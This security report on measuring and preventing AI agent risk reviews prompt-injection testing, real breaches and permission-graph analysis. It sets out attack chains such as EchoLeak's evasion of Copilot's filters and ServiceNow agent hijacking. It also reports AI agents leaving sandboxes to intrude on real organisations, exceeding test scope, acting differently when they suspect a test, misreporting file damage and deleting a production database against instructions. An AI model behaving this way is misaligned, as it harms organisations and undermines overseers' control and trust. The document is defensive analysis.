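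The main reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on half of a company's agents and never on the other half. The average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen agent has only a 50% chance of success. If she picks a new agent at random for each attempt, she has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats these two cases separately. The average rate is enough to calculate the risk when each attempt has a new target, but when all attempts are on one target, the risk also depends on how much the targets vary.

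Repeating the same message adds less information than trying a new one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates from tests of a very small model that ten varied attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for one message sent ten times. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a larger effect in a 2025 test of an older Claude model. Repeating each of five attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100%. A tester who sends one email 60 times therefore learns much less than the table suggests about how the agent would handle a different email.

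### Attackers who learn from failure

Real attackers can also change their approach after each failure, while many tests use a fixed set of attacks. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack on that Claude model succeeded 11% of the time. It then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for the model and tried them on tasks not used during development. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

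Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 shows that many failed attempts by one attacker don't rule out success by a stronger one. Gray Swan had trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, and in 13 scenarios all 200 attempts failed. The rule of three would put that attacker's success rate in each of those 13 below 1.5%. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in every scenario.

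Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it was tested on, and a real attacker usually can't practise on a company's own agents. That is a good reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast. The earlier figure still isn't a good measure of safety, though, because CAISI's attacks worked well on tasks that CAISI had not used to develop them.

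People can be just as persistent. In the prompt injection contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that got past a defence first failed an average of 89 times against text classifiers and 506 times against a language model acting as judge. A few very persistent teams raised these averages, and many others must have succeeded sooner. Even so, a 60-attempt test could easily have ended before the first success.

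### Testing on live systems

Trying an attack on the company's real invoice agent is the simplest way to find out whether it works, but a successful test could send out suppliers' bank details or pay a false invoice. Even a failed test could leave hostile text in the agent's memory. The company can consent to these risks for its own systems, but not for a supplier who receives a strange email or a firm whose server the agent contacts.

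Automated attackers add to the risk because they may not stay within the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It also describes how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case involving Claude. In all four Claude cases, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic notified the organisations afterwards but had not asked their permission beforehand.

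In another case, the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, with effects on real people and organisations. These were tests of the models' hacking skills, with some safeguards off, so the rate doesn't apply to a scan of a company's agents. But a company that lets a language model attack its systems faces the same kind of risk, and a sandbox reduces it only if somebody has checked that the sandbox is isolated.

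### Copies that differ from the original

Testing on a copy avoids most of these harms, but the copy may behave differently from the live agent. For example, an attack that would work in production will fail if the copy of the invoice agent uses a test account with no access to bank details. The copy may also lack the company's mail filter, in which case an attack that the filter would block will succeed. A tester has to compare the copy's credentials, tools, memory and safeguards with those of the live agent before relying on a success or a failure on the copy.

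The model that answers an attack may not even be the one named in the report. When a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. In the coding test with Gray Swan's first attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts aimed at Fable 5.1, and every success was against Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the filter had let those requests through, so they may have been easier to resist. A company that tested Fable 5.1 without this fallback would not be testing the product its staff use.

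Settings can also change without the tester noticing. Gray Swan found that a default setting had changed, so some earlier results labelled "without thinking" came from models that had reasoned before answering. Anthropic's card corrected those results.

Finally, a model may act differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of transcripts in audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The audits were not injection tests, but if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a failed attack on an obviously artificial copy will make the live agent look safer than it is.

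A company can narrow the gap by testing on the copy until it finds an attack that works, then running only a harmless version of that attack on the live agent. For the invoice agent, the company could create a fictitious supplier and check whether a planted email makes the agent send that supplier's details to an address the company owns.

### When the model changes

A test result can also go out of date when the vendor updates the model, even if the company changes nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Newer models don't always improve, though. Fable 5.1 did worse than the earlier Opus 5 against Gray Swan's first coding attacker, but better against the stronger one.

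Scores can also change while the model's name stays the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 at launch, within 15 attempts, on Gray Swan's general test. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 reported 4.8% for Opus 5, but on a test that included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The rise may come from a harder test, so a company comparing the two numbers might wrongly conclude that the model had become weaker.

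After an update, testers can rerun the attacks that used to work. If one still succeeds, the weakness remains. If it fails, they can't tell whether the weakness has gone or the old attack no longer fits, as Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Hacks Agents*. Their program therefore looks for the reason an attack worked and tests that explanation, so that it can build new attacks on the same weakness.

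Rerunning old attacks is more useful when a company moves to a less robust model than when it moves to a more robust one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts and succeeded against all 13 models at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. If a company switches to a more robust model and its old attacks fail, it has learned little about whether attacks designed for the new model would work.

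Retesting after every update is practical for a few agents but slow for all of an organization's agents. At AgentLens's average of 40 minutes per agent, testing 500 agents would take about two weeks on one machine, and the vendor could update the model again before the tests finished.

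## Would these methods have revealed known breaches in advance?

Real flaws and breaches are a harder test of these methods than benchmarks and staged attacks, which use problems that researchers chose. In each case, some steps were on record beforehand in settings, code or public files. Others depended on a vendor's private code or on a theft at another company, which the victim could not have found with any graph or scan.

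### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a user's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside the user's organization could make Copilot leak this data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sends an email worded like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the email's instructions, and puts confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

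The attack got past three safeguards. The email's wording evaded a prompt-injection classifier. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed an alternative way of writing them. Copilot's display also blocked images from unapproved sites, so the researchers sent the image request through an approved Microsoft Teams service.

A customer could have seen two parts of Willison's trifecta in the settings, because Copilot could read both private files and email from strangers. The settings would not have shown the third part, a way to send data out. Copilot had no tool for sending email, and the data left through the display of its answer, so a toxic flow search of its tools would probably have reported nothing. Microsoft had the code and could have found the gap in the link filter by trying every way of writing a link, but only an attack test could show that the whole chain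 worked. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published it, and knew of no attacks on customers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The stolen data was sent out from the provider's servers, so a customer monitoring its own computers and network might have seen no sign of the theft.

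In the GitHub case, the route by which private data could leave was plainly visible. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs used GitHub's official MCP server to connect Claude Desktop to an account with public and private repositories. The researchers filed a public issue containing instructions, then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and published what it found, including the account owner's salary and plans to move to South America, in a proposed change to the public repository.

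The server's list of tools and the account's permissions showed every link in this chain. A scan of the server's code would not have helped, because the code had no flaw. Invariant Labs says its automated flow analyser found the path, which makes this the only one of these cases where a method of this kind found the problem first. But Invariant Labs was promoting the analyser, and its announcement doesn't give the number of other flows the analyser reported.

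In August, GitHub (2025) began checking the server's tool calls on public repositories for exposed credentials. This blocks a common kind of theft, but it would probably not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

#### Two routes to one ServiceNow agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, published two ways to misuse its agents. The first, which AppOmni described in late 2025, starts with a user who can create tickets but can't read other people's. She writes instructions in the description of her own ticket. When an administrator asks a ticket-sorting agent to process the ticket, that agent calls a more powerful one, which copies a confidential ticket into hers. Both agents have the administrator's permissions because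 the administrator started the task.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the attack. Three default settings made the attack possible: the language model supported searching for other agents, agents on the same chat channel joined one team, and agents could discover any published teammate. ServiceNow said this behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. A graph built from the three settings could have shown the link from the weak agent to the powerful one, which a scan of either agent alone would have missed.

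The second flaw, published in January 2026, let an outsider impersonate any user whose email address she knew. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow had given every customer the same built-in secret for certain connections, which identified users by email address alone. Costello posed as an administrator and got the record management agent, which the ticket attack had also used, to create a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before acting. Costello couldn't see the question, but waited a few seconds and sent an approval. A graph that counted this confirmation as a safeguard would have been wrong, because the attacker was the one who gave it.

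Customers could see that the powerful agent was active, but not that an outsider could reach it through an internal workflow, which ServiceNow did not let them open in its design tool. The workflow could start any active agent, although administrators generally believed that an agent had to be deployed to a chat channel first. A customer's graph would probably have shown the agent with no connection to it from outside. ServiceNow was much better placed to find the flaw, by reviewing its code or attacking its own product. Customers could at least have reduced the danger by switching off unused agents.

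ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after AppOmni reported it, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in a vulnerability database, lists exploitation as "none".

### Attacks on real companies

Salesloft Drift is an AI sales assistant that companies connect to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* (McDermott) reports that attackers were inside Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of Salesforce data, which they searched for passwords and cloud access keys. Larsen told reporters that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations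 (Enterprise Security Tech, *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*).

A graph could have shown a customer that Drift had access to its Salesforce records, and a search of those records for stored passwords could have shown what else a thief would gain. These findings might have persuaded the customer to restrict Drift's access or remove the passwords. But customers could not see the theft inside Salesloft, and scanning Salesforce would not have helped because its core platform had no flaw. Testing the assistant with hostile messages would not have helped either, because the attackers had valid tokens and did not need to manipulate a language model.

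Vercel, a web hosting company, suffered a similar breach in 2026 through a product it had never bought. Context.ai offered an office suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions. Attackers broke into Context.ai's systems and probably stole the token that gave the suite this access. Vercel (2026) says the attackers took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into Vercel's systems, and read settings stored by a limited number of customers. Such settings can include passwords and access keys.

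SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that the employee's consent created a connection in Vercel's attack graph that nobody had mapped. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, but Vercel would still not have known which AI tools its staff had connected. SpecterOps has an interest in this conclusion because it sells software for mapping such connections. It is still right that this one was unmapped, and Vercel could have looked for it. After the breach, Vercel published the application's identifier and urged other companies' Google administrators to check for it. A list of approved suppliers would have missed the tool, because Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

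A warning from Context.ai was unlikely to come in time. The company detected the intrusion in March and informed one customer, but learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attackers had probably also taken tokens.

#### Cline's issue-sorting agent

The third attack probably did involve prompt injection. In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up a Claude agent to sort issues filed on its GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by filing an issue, and that the agent could run commands. An attacker could therefore hide instructions in an issue's title and make the agent run code. The agent could read Cline's repository but not change it. However, it shared a cache (files stored to save time) with the job that published new versions each night. An attacker who planted altered files in the cache could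 take over that job and steal its publishing tokens.

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. Cline replaced it some eight hours later, after about 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no theft of user data, so the harm was small compared with what the token made possible.

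Security researcher Adnan Khan had found the flaw in late December. His *Clinejection* (2026) shows that the public workflow file listed who could start the agent and which tools it could use. A scanner with a rule against letting strangers start an agent that runs commands would have flagged the file. Khan also tried the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted code in every attempt.

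The next step was harder to see because the sorting agent's file did not mention the cache. GitHub lets all of a repository's workflows use the same cache, and a graph would have needed to include that rule to connect the agent to the nightly job. Khan later found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He could not tell whether they had got in through the agent, though he considered it the most obvious route.

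Cline had a full report of the problem long before the attack. Khan sent it on 1 January, but Cline did not act until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong one. The token management page Cline used to check showed no active tokens, although the stolen one still worked. Cline now tests the old credential directly.

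### Tests with an open connection

Anthropic's hacking tests, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, went wrong because people were mistaken about what their own machines could reach. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the open internet connection. A graph based on the tests' description would have shown no link to the internet, but trying to open an outside web page from each machine would have revealed the connection in minutes. Anthropic agrees that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

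The organisations that were broken into did not always notice either. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the first group of incidents, and neither had detected anything. WorkOS, a software company, did notice a similar intrusion in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a researcher's hacking agent left its test environment, apparently by accident, and took customer records from an internal sales tool. WorkOS spotted an unusually high number of queries five days after the first confirmed access. An outside scan might have found earlier that the tool was open to the public internet.

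Anthropic's first review missed an incident even though the company knew what to look for. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts the review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

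### One path among thousands

Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2.3 million for every incident it found. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic made the search broad on purpose and had a model to read the results, but a record of a breach in the data doesn't mean that anyone would have found it. Automated review has weaknesses too. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the incident that worried the company most, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

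Paths in a graph have the same problem. The warning about GitHub's server would have been correct for anyone who let an agent read public issues through an account with private repositories. ServiceNow's default settings would have produced a warning for many of the customers who kept them. Warnings this common are a good reason for the vendor to change its product, but they don't help a customer decide what to fix first.

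Ranking can make a long list manageable if it uses the right facts. Suppose each of a company's 2,000 employees has connected five outside applications to a work account, making 10,000 connections. Perhaps 400 of these give full access to the employee's mail and files, 100 of those 400 are to applications that nobody approved, and ten of those 100 belong to employees who can reach production systems. An administrator could check those ten in a morning, and a connection like the one at Vercel would probably be among them.

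That ranking benefits from hindsight, though. Companies had connected Drift deliberately, so a filter for unapproved applications would have removed it from the list. Without that filter, if one in ten of the 400 connections still belonged to employees with production access, the administrator would have 40 to check. That is still practical, but Drift might not be among the 40 either, because the attackers valued it for its access to Salesforce records, not for one employee's access to production.

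Cline's agent would have ranked low on a list sorted by permissions, since it could not change the code. It would have ranked near the top of a list of agents that strangers could start and that could run commands, and that list should be short at most companies. This rule does not depend on hindsight, since Khan notes that the security company Aikido had already published the same pattern of misconfiguration. But a short list is useful only if somebody acts on it, and Cline left a single, detailed report unanswered for more than five weeks.

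Severity scores would not have determined the order either. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both described it as exploitable over a network without an account or any action by the user.

These cases don't show how many false alarms a method would have raised, because they include only paths that somebody used or demonstrated. A fairer test would be to fix the rules first, run them on many companies' settings, and wait to see where attackers get in. Until somebody does that, the last column of this table is only a judgement about what could have helped.

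| Case | Known harm | Links visible beforehand | Method most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None | Copilot's access to private files and outside email, but not the way out | Attack test by Microsoft |
| GitHub MCP leak | None, a demonstration | All | Graph of information flow |
| ServiceNow, agents recruiting agents | None, a demonstration | All, in default settings | Graph with lines between agents |
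| ServiceNow, impersonation | None | The powerful agent, but not the route to it | Code review or attack test by ServiceNow |
| Salesloft Drift | Data theft, with over 700 organisations potentially affected | Drift's access to customer records | Access graph, to limit the loss |
| Vercel | Exposure of some customers' stored settings | The AI tool's access to an employee's account | Inventory of connected applications |
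| Cline | Unwanted software in about 4,000 downloads | Who could start the agent, and its tools | Scan of the workflow file |
| Anthropic's tests | Intrusions into real organisations' systems | The open connection, if anyone had tried it | Connection check before each test |

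## What can a clean result not show?

A Salesloft Drift customer who scanned Salesforce the day before the thefts began could have got a clean result. How much a clean result shows depends on the method. When a test attack fails, a better one might still succeed, and scanners miss many bad skills. A permission graph can sometimes support a much stronger conclusion.

Suppose a graph contains every line of authority in the estate and has no route from the invoice agent to the payroll database. If the database enforces its permissions correctly, it will refuse any request the agent makes. This holds whether a hostile email, a misunderstanding or a model update led to the request, because the database checks the account that sent the request and not what prompted it.

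The conclusion fails if the graph is missing a line. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, points out that agents also inherit authority from the machine they run on, such as passwords in environment variables, which are settings that programs on the machine can read. A graph of the agent's own permissions would leave these out. In Goel's small experiment, an agent without safeguards made unsafe use of this authority in all ten runs. Network connections are easy to miss too. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 22 incidents, and 19 involved an open connection out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

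Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a five-line route to payroll exists. If the software records each real line 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, it will miss such a route 41% of the time, so a clean result lowers the chance only to about 15%. If it records each line 99% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. BloodHound also leaves out some relationships, which weakens its clean results in the same way.

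A route on the graph shows only that the step is possible. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* makes this point about information flow. A graph of permissions can show that data could move from one place to another, but not whether it has.

### Two results about permissions that spread

Permissions also change, often because somebody uses one permission to grant another. Even a complete graph of today's permissions may therefore not show whether the invoice agent could ever read payroll.

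Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question for computer systems in general in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described a system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program), a column for each object (such as a file) and a list of rights in each cell. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not have it before. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system and starting table, whether a given right can leak.

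The proof uses the table as a computer. Each subject stands for one cell of the computer's memory, ownership puts the subjects in order, and the rights a subject has over itself record what its cell contains. The commands can then run any program one step at a time, creating a new subject whenever the program needs more memory. A particular right appears only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore always predict whether a program will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

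If commands can't create anything, the table has a finite number of possible states and the question becomes decidable, but answering it can still take far too long. A table with ten subjects, ten objects and four kinds of right has 400 yes-or-no entries, and so about 10¹²⁰ possible states. Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of them in the main theorem, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

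Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a much more encouraging result for a model called take-grant, which has only four rules for changing permissions:

- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right it holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new point and have any rights over it.
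- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights it holds.

Checking whether a right can spread takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if subjects can create any number of new nodes. The test looks for certain chains of take and grant edges in the starting graph, so it doesn't have to simulate the creation of new nodes.

A plain search along the arrows would still miss some leaks. Suppose agent A has the take right over agent B and can read a database, D. No arrow leads from B to A or D, but B can gain access to D if A cooperates. B first creates a new point, V, with take and grant rights over it. A takes from B the right to grant to V, and uses it to give V the right to read D. B then takes that right from V. Both agents must take part, which could happen if one attacker controlled both.

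### Snapshots and estates that change themselves

A fixed snapshot of an estate is closer to the take-grant model. Some of its edges, such as the right to reset another user's password, work like take rights. The snapshot has a finite number of nodes and edges, so a search for paths always finishes. The analysis is even easier if nobody can create anything.

An estate whose agents create other agents and hand out permissions is closer to the 1976 model, especially if its rules can be complicated. Creation alone doesn't make the question undecidable, since it is decidable in take-grant, which also allows creation. Bishop describes a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo for systems in which nobody can delete anything. An algorithm can decide whether a right will leak if each command checks only one condition before acting, but no algorithm works for all such systems if commands can check two.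 An agent platform could easily have a rule with two conditions, such as letting an agent create a helper if it owns the template and has a manager's approval.

A particular company's question may still have an answer. Harrison and colleagues explained that their theorem rules out a universal method, but not a proof about one system or an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. The practical lesson is to restrict the rules. For example, an algorithm can always determine whether a right can leak in a class of systems where a new subject never has more rights than its creator and different types of subject can't create one another in a circle. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends a similar restriction for AI agents: an agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this is difficult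 because a permission is easy to pass on but hard to narrow.

Even a proof that no right can leak applies only to the model of the system. Bishop calls a model "safe" if the right can't leak, but calls the real system "secure" only if it also implements the model correctly. A bug in the payroll database could give the agent access that no graph would show.

### Why reading a prompt cannot predict a model

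An analyst can read permissions because they are written down as rules, but no such rules specify what the invoice agent will do with tomorrow's email.

Ordinary programs can be hard to predict too. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can read every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has a given behaviour. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent only accesses approved APIs" as an example of such a behaviour. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is harmless if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Watching it run could prove it harmful but never harmless. If programs have a time limit, an algorithm can always decide correctly, but it must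 run some of them for almost the whole limit.

Programmers can usually avoid this problem by writing code that is easy to check. If the report-reading tool rejects every path outside its folder, a reviewer can confirm that from a few lines of code. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases were atypical and came mainly from programs designed to be hard.

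Testers can't in practice try every input to a language model. Its inputs are limited in length, so their number is finite, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 1,000 tokens. The code around the model shows what text the model receives and which tools it can call, but the choice of tool depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet read as a set of rules. Telling the model in its prompt never to reveal bank details makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out.

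Failure is also hard to define. A request to send a supplier's bank details may be legitimate if it comes from the head of finance but an attack if it comes from a stranger. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce any text, a perfect output filter exists only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. The theorem does not address how often real filters make mistakes, so an imperfect filter can still be very useful.

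Amer and colleagues find that more can be guaranteed at the point of action. If a monitor sees every action beforehand and can stop it, it can perfectly enforce a rule such as "never call the delete function". An analyst can get a similar guarantee in advance by assuming, as AgentFlow does, that the model might make any call the program permits. If the analysis covers every permitted call and finds no route, the result holds for any model. However, this kind of analysis will also report many routes that no model would take.

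### Declared, allowed and done

A clean result can also mislead readers who take it as evidence about something the scan didn't check. In their study of ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang separate three things that each need their own evidence: what a skill declares, what the host (the program and machine that run the agent) allows, and what happens when the agent acts.

| Layer | Question about the invoice agent | Evidence needed | What remains open |
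|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | Does the mail tool's description mention sending? | Tool descriptions, skill text and code | Whether the description is true |
| Allowed | Could the agent send mail at 9 o'clock? | Permissions, tool list and sandbox settings in force at that time | Whether it sent anything |
| Done | Did it send mail at 9 o'clock? | Records from the mail server or host | What it will do tomorrow |

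Declarations are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. MCP servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but Model Context Protocol (2026) describes these labels as hints, which an agent program must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. By default, the protocol cautiously treats a tool with no labels as one that may make destructive changes.

Skills rarely declare their capabilities in a form that software can read. Xiong and Zhang used a program to look for signs of 12 privileged capabilities, such as running commands. Of its 153,986 matches, only 450 came from formal declarations, and the rest came from the skills' wording. The program could not read 851 skills, so they recorded those skills' capabilities as "unknown" rather than "absent". A dashboard that left both blank would make an unreadable skill look as if it had no privileged capabilities.

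Goli (2026) notes in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that a company's policy of granting minimal access does not prove that an agent had minimal access when an incident took place. An investigator needs a record of the permissions in force on the host at that moment.

Records of what the agent did can also be too coarse. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes emails through a shell, a tool that runs any command. A log of tool calls would show that the agent used the shell, but not which emails it deleted. The agent's own account is not a reliable substitute. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account.

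### How quickly results go out of date

A result can be correct on the day of the scan and wrong a week later. A new permission can open an attack route, a new tool can complete a dangerous combination, and a model update can weaken a previously tested safety property, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns. Remote MCP servers are especially hard to track because their owners can change them without telling the companies that use them.

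*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry. Just over half had changed their description, packages or web address, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a customer's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a trusted server becomes malicious. According to *MCP-38* (2026), agent programs don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

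The figure of one half covers only servers with more than one published version, and it falls to about 21% across all 21,643 servers in the registry. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, while about three quarters of the entries observed often enough never changed. The registry does not record tool definitions, so these figures leave out changes to the tools themselves. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the earliest versions and withdrawn another 22.1%.

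#### Rescanning

Rescanning everything once a month is simple, but it leaves a change unexamined for about 15 days on average. Rescanning only the servers that change most takes less effort, but it missed most changes when Bharti tested it, because most of the servers that changed had no history of changing. Rescanning the top 5% of servers, ranked by past changes, caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10% once new servers were included.

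Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) changes, and occasionally rescanning everything. The work is manageable because, at the average rate Bharti measured, a company using 200 servers would have about one changed description to check every two or three days.

#### Fixing versions

A company can also tell its software to keep using the version that passed the scan. This works best for programs that the company runs itself, but it also blocks repairs until somebody approves a newer version. It gives less protection if a program relies on an outside service. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began giving different responses even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers. A fingerprint of a tool's definition would not catch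 a change in the tool's behaviour if the definition stayed the same.

#### Checking at the moment of use

ProbeID checks behaviour instead. When a company approves a tool, ProbeID sends it a range of test inputs and stores the responses. Before an agent uses the tool, ProbeID repeats a secret selection of those inputs and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much. In one test with altered tools, this reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9 out of 16. Two of the altered tools always passed because none of the stored inputs triggered the change. ProbeID would also miss a tool that gave its usual response while secretly copying data elsewhere. It would be hard to use on a payment tool, because testing the tool would mean making payments.

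Checking permissions at the moment of use is more reliable because it uses current permissions. If an administrator removed the invoice agent's access to the finance database this morning, the database will refuse the agent's next request, however old the graph is. But the check doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it still has.

### Harm without an attacker

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live production database without any attacker involved. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission.

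Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt this incident offline. They gave current models a software project whose tests used the production database, so running the tests would erase it. In a control version, the tests used a temporary database and everything else was the same. The models erased production data in about half of the sessions where the tests used the production database, and in none of the 15 control sessions. The danger therefore came from an ordinary feature of the setup that the models failed to notice.

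The researchers rebuilt 96 incidents in this way. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the suspected cause. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real harm, 62 involved no attacker, so a defence that looks for hostile instructions would find none in them. All five models also did more harm in the rebuilt incidents without an attacker than in those with prompt injection.

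The share of 62 in 72 is not a reliable estimate for agents in general, because the researchers favoured incidents with detailed sources. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) found a more even split among 487 public records. Of these, 87 failures without an attacker and 92 attacks or attempted attacks in the wild had caused real harm. Their registry also covers cases where an AI system was the target or a person acted on its output. Neither collection can show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs went well or how many failures stayed private.

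A search for attack paths can easily miss this kind of harm. If an agent reads only trusted text and has a tool that deletes files, toxic flow analysis reports no destructive flow, because no untrusted content comes in. Testing the agent on ordinary tasks helps, but 15 runs without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of about 20%. A warning can also help, but only if whoever writes it already knows about the danger. Adding a note that named the danger and its consequence after each tool's output reduced the rate of harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the danger left the rate between 83% and 98%.

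A permission graph is more useful here if the analyst starts the search from the agent instead of from an attacker. The search then shows everything the agent could damage, whatever the cause. Replit's agent held credentials for the production database, so a complete graph would have shown that it could delete the data. The analyst could also check whether the agent could delete the backups. This matters because, in the study of file damage, 40% of cases with a known outcome ended in permanent loss of at least some data.

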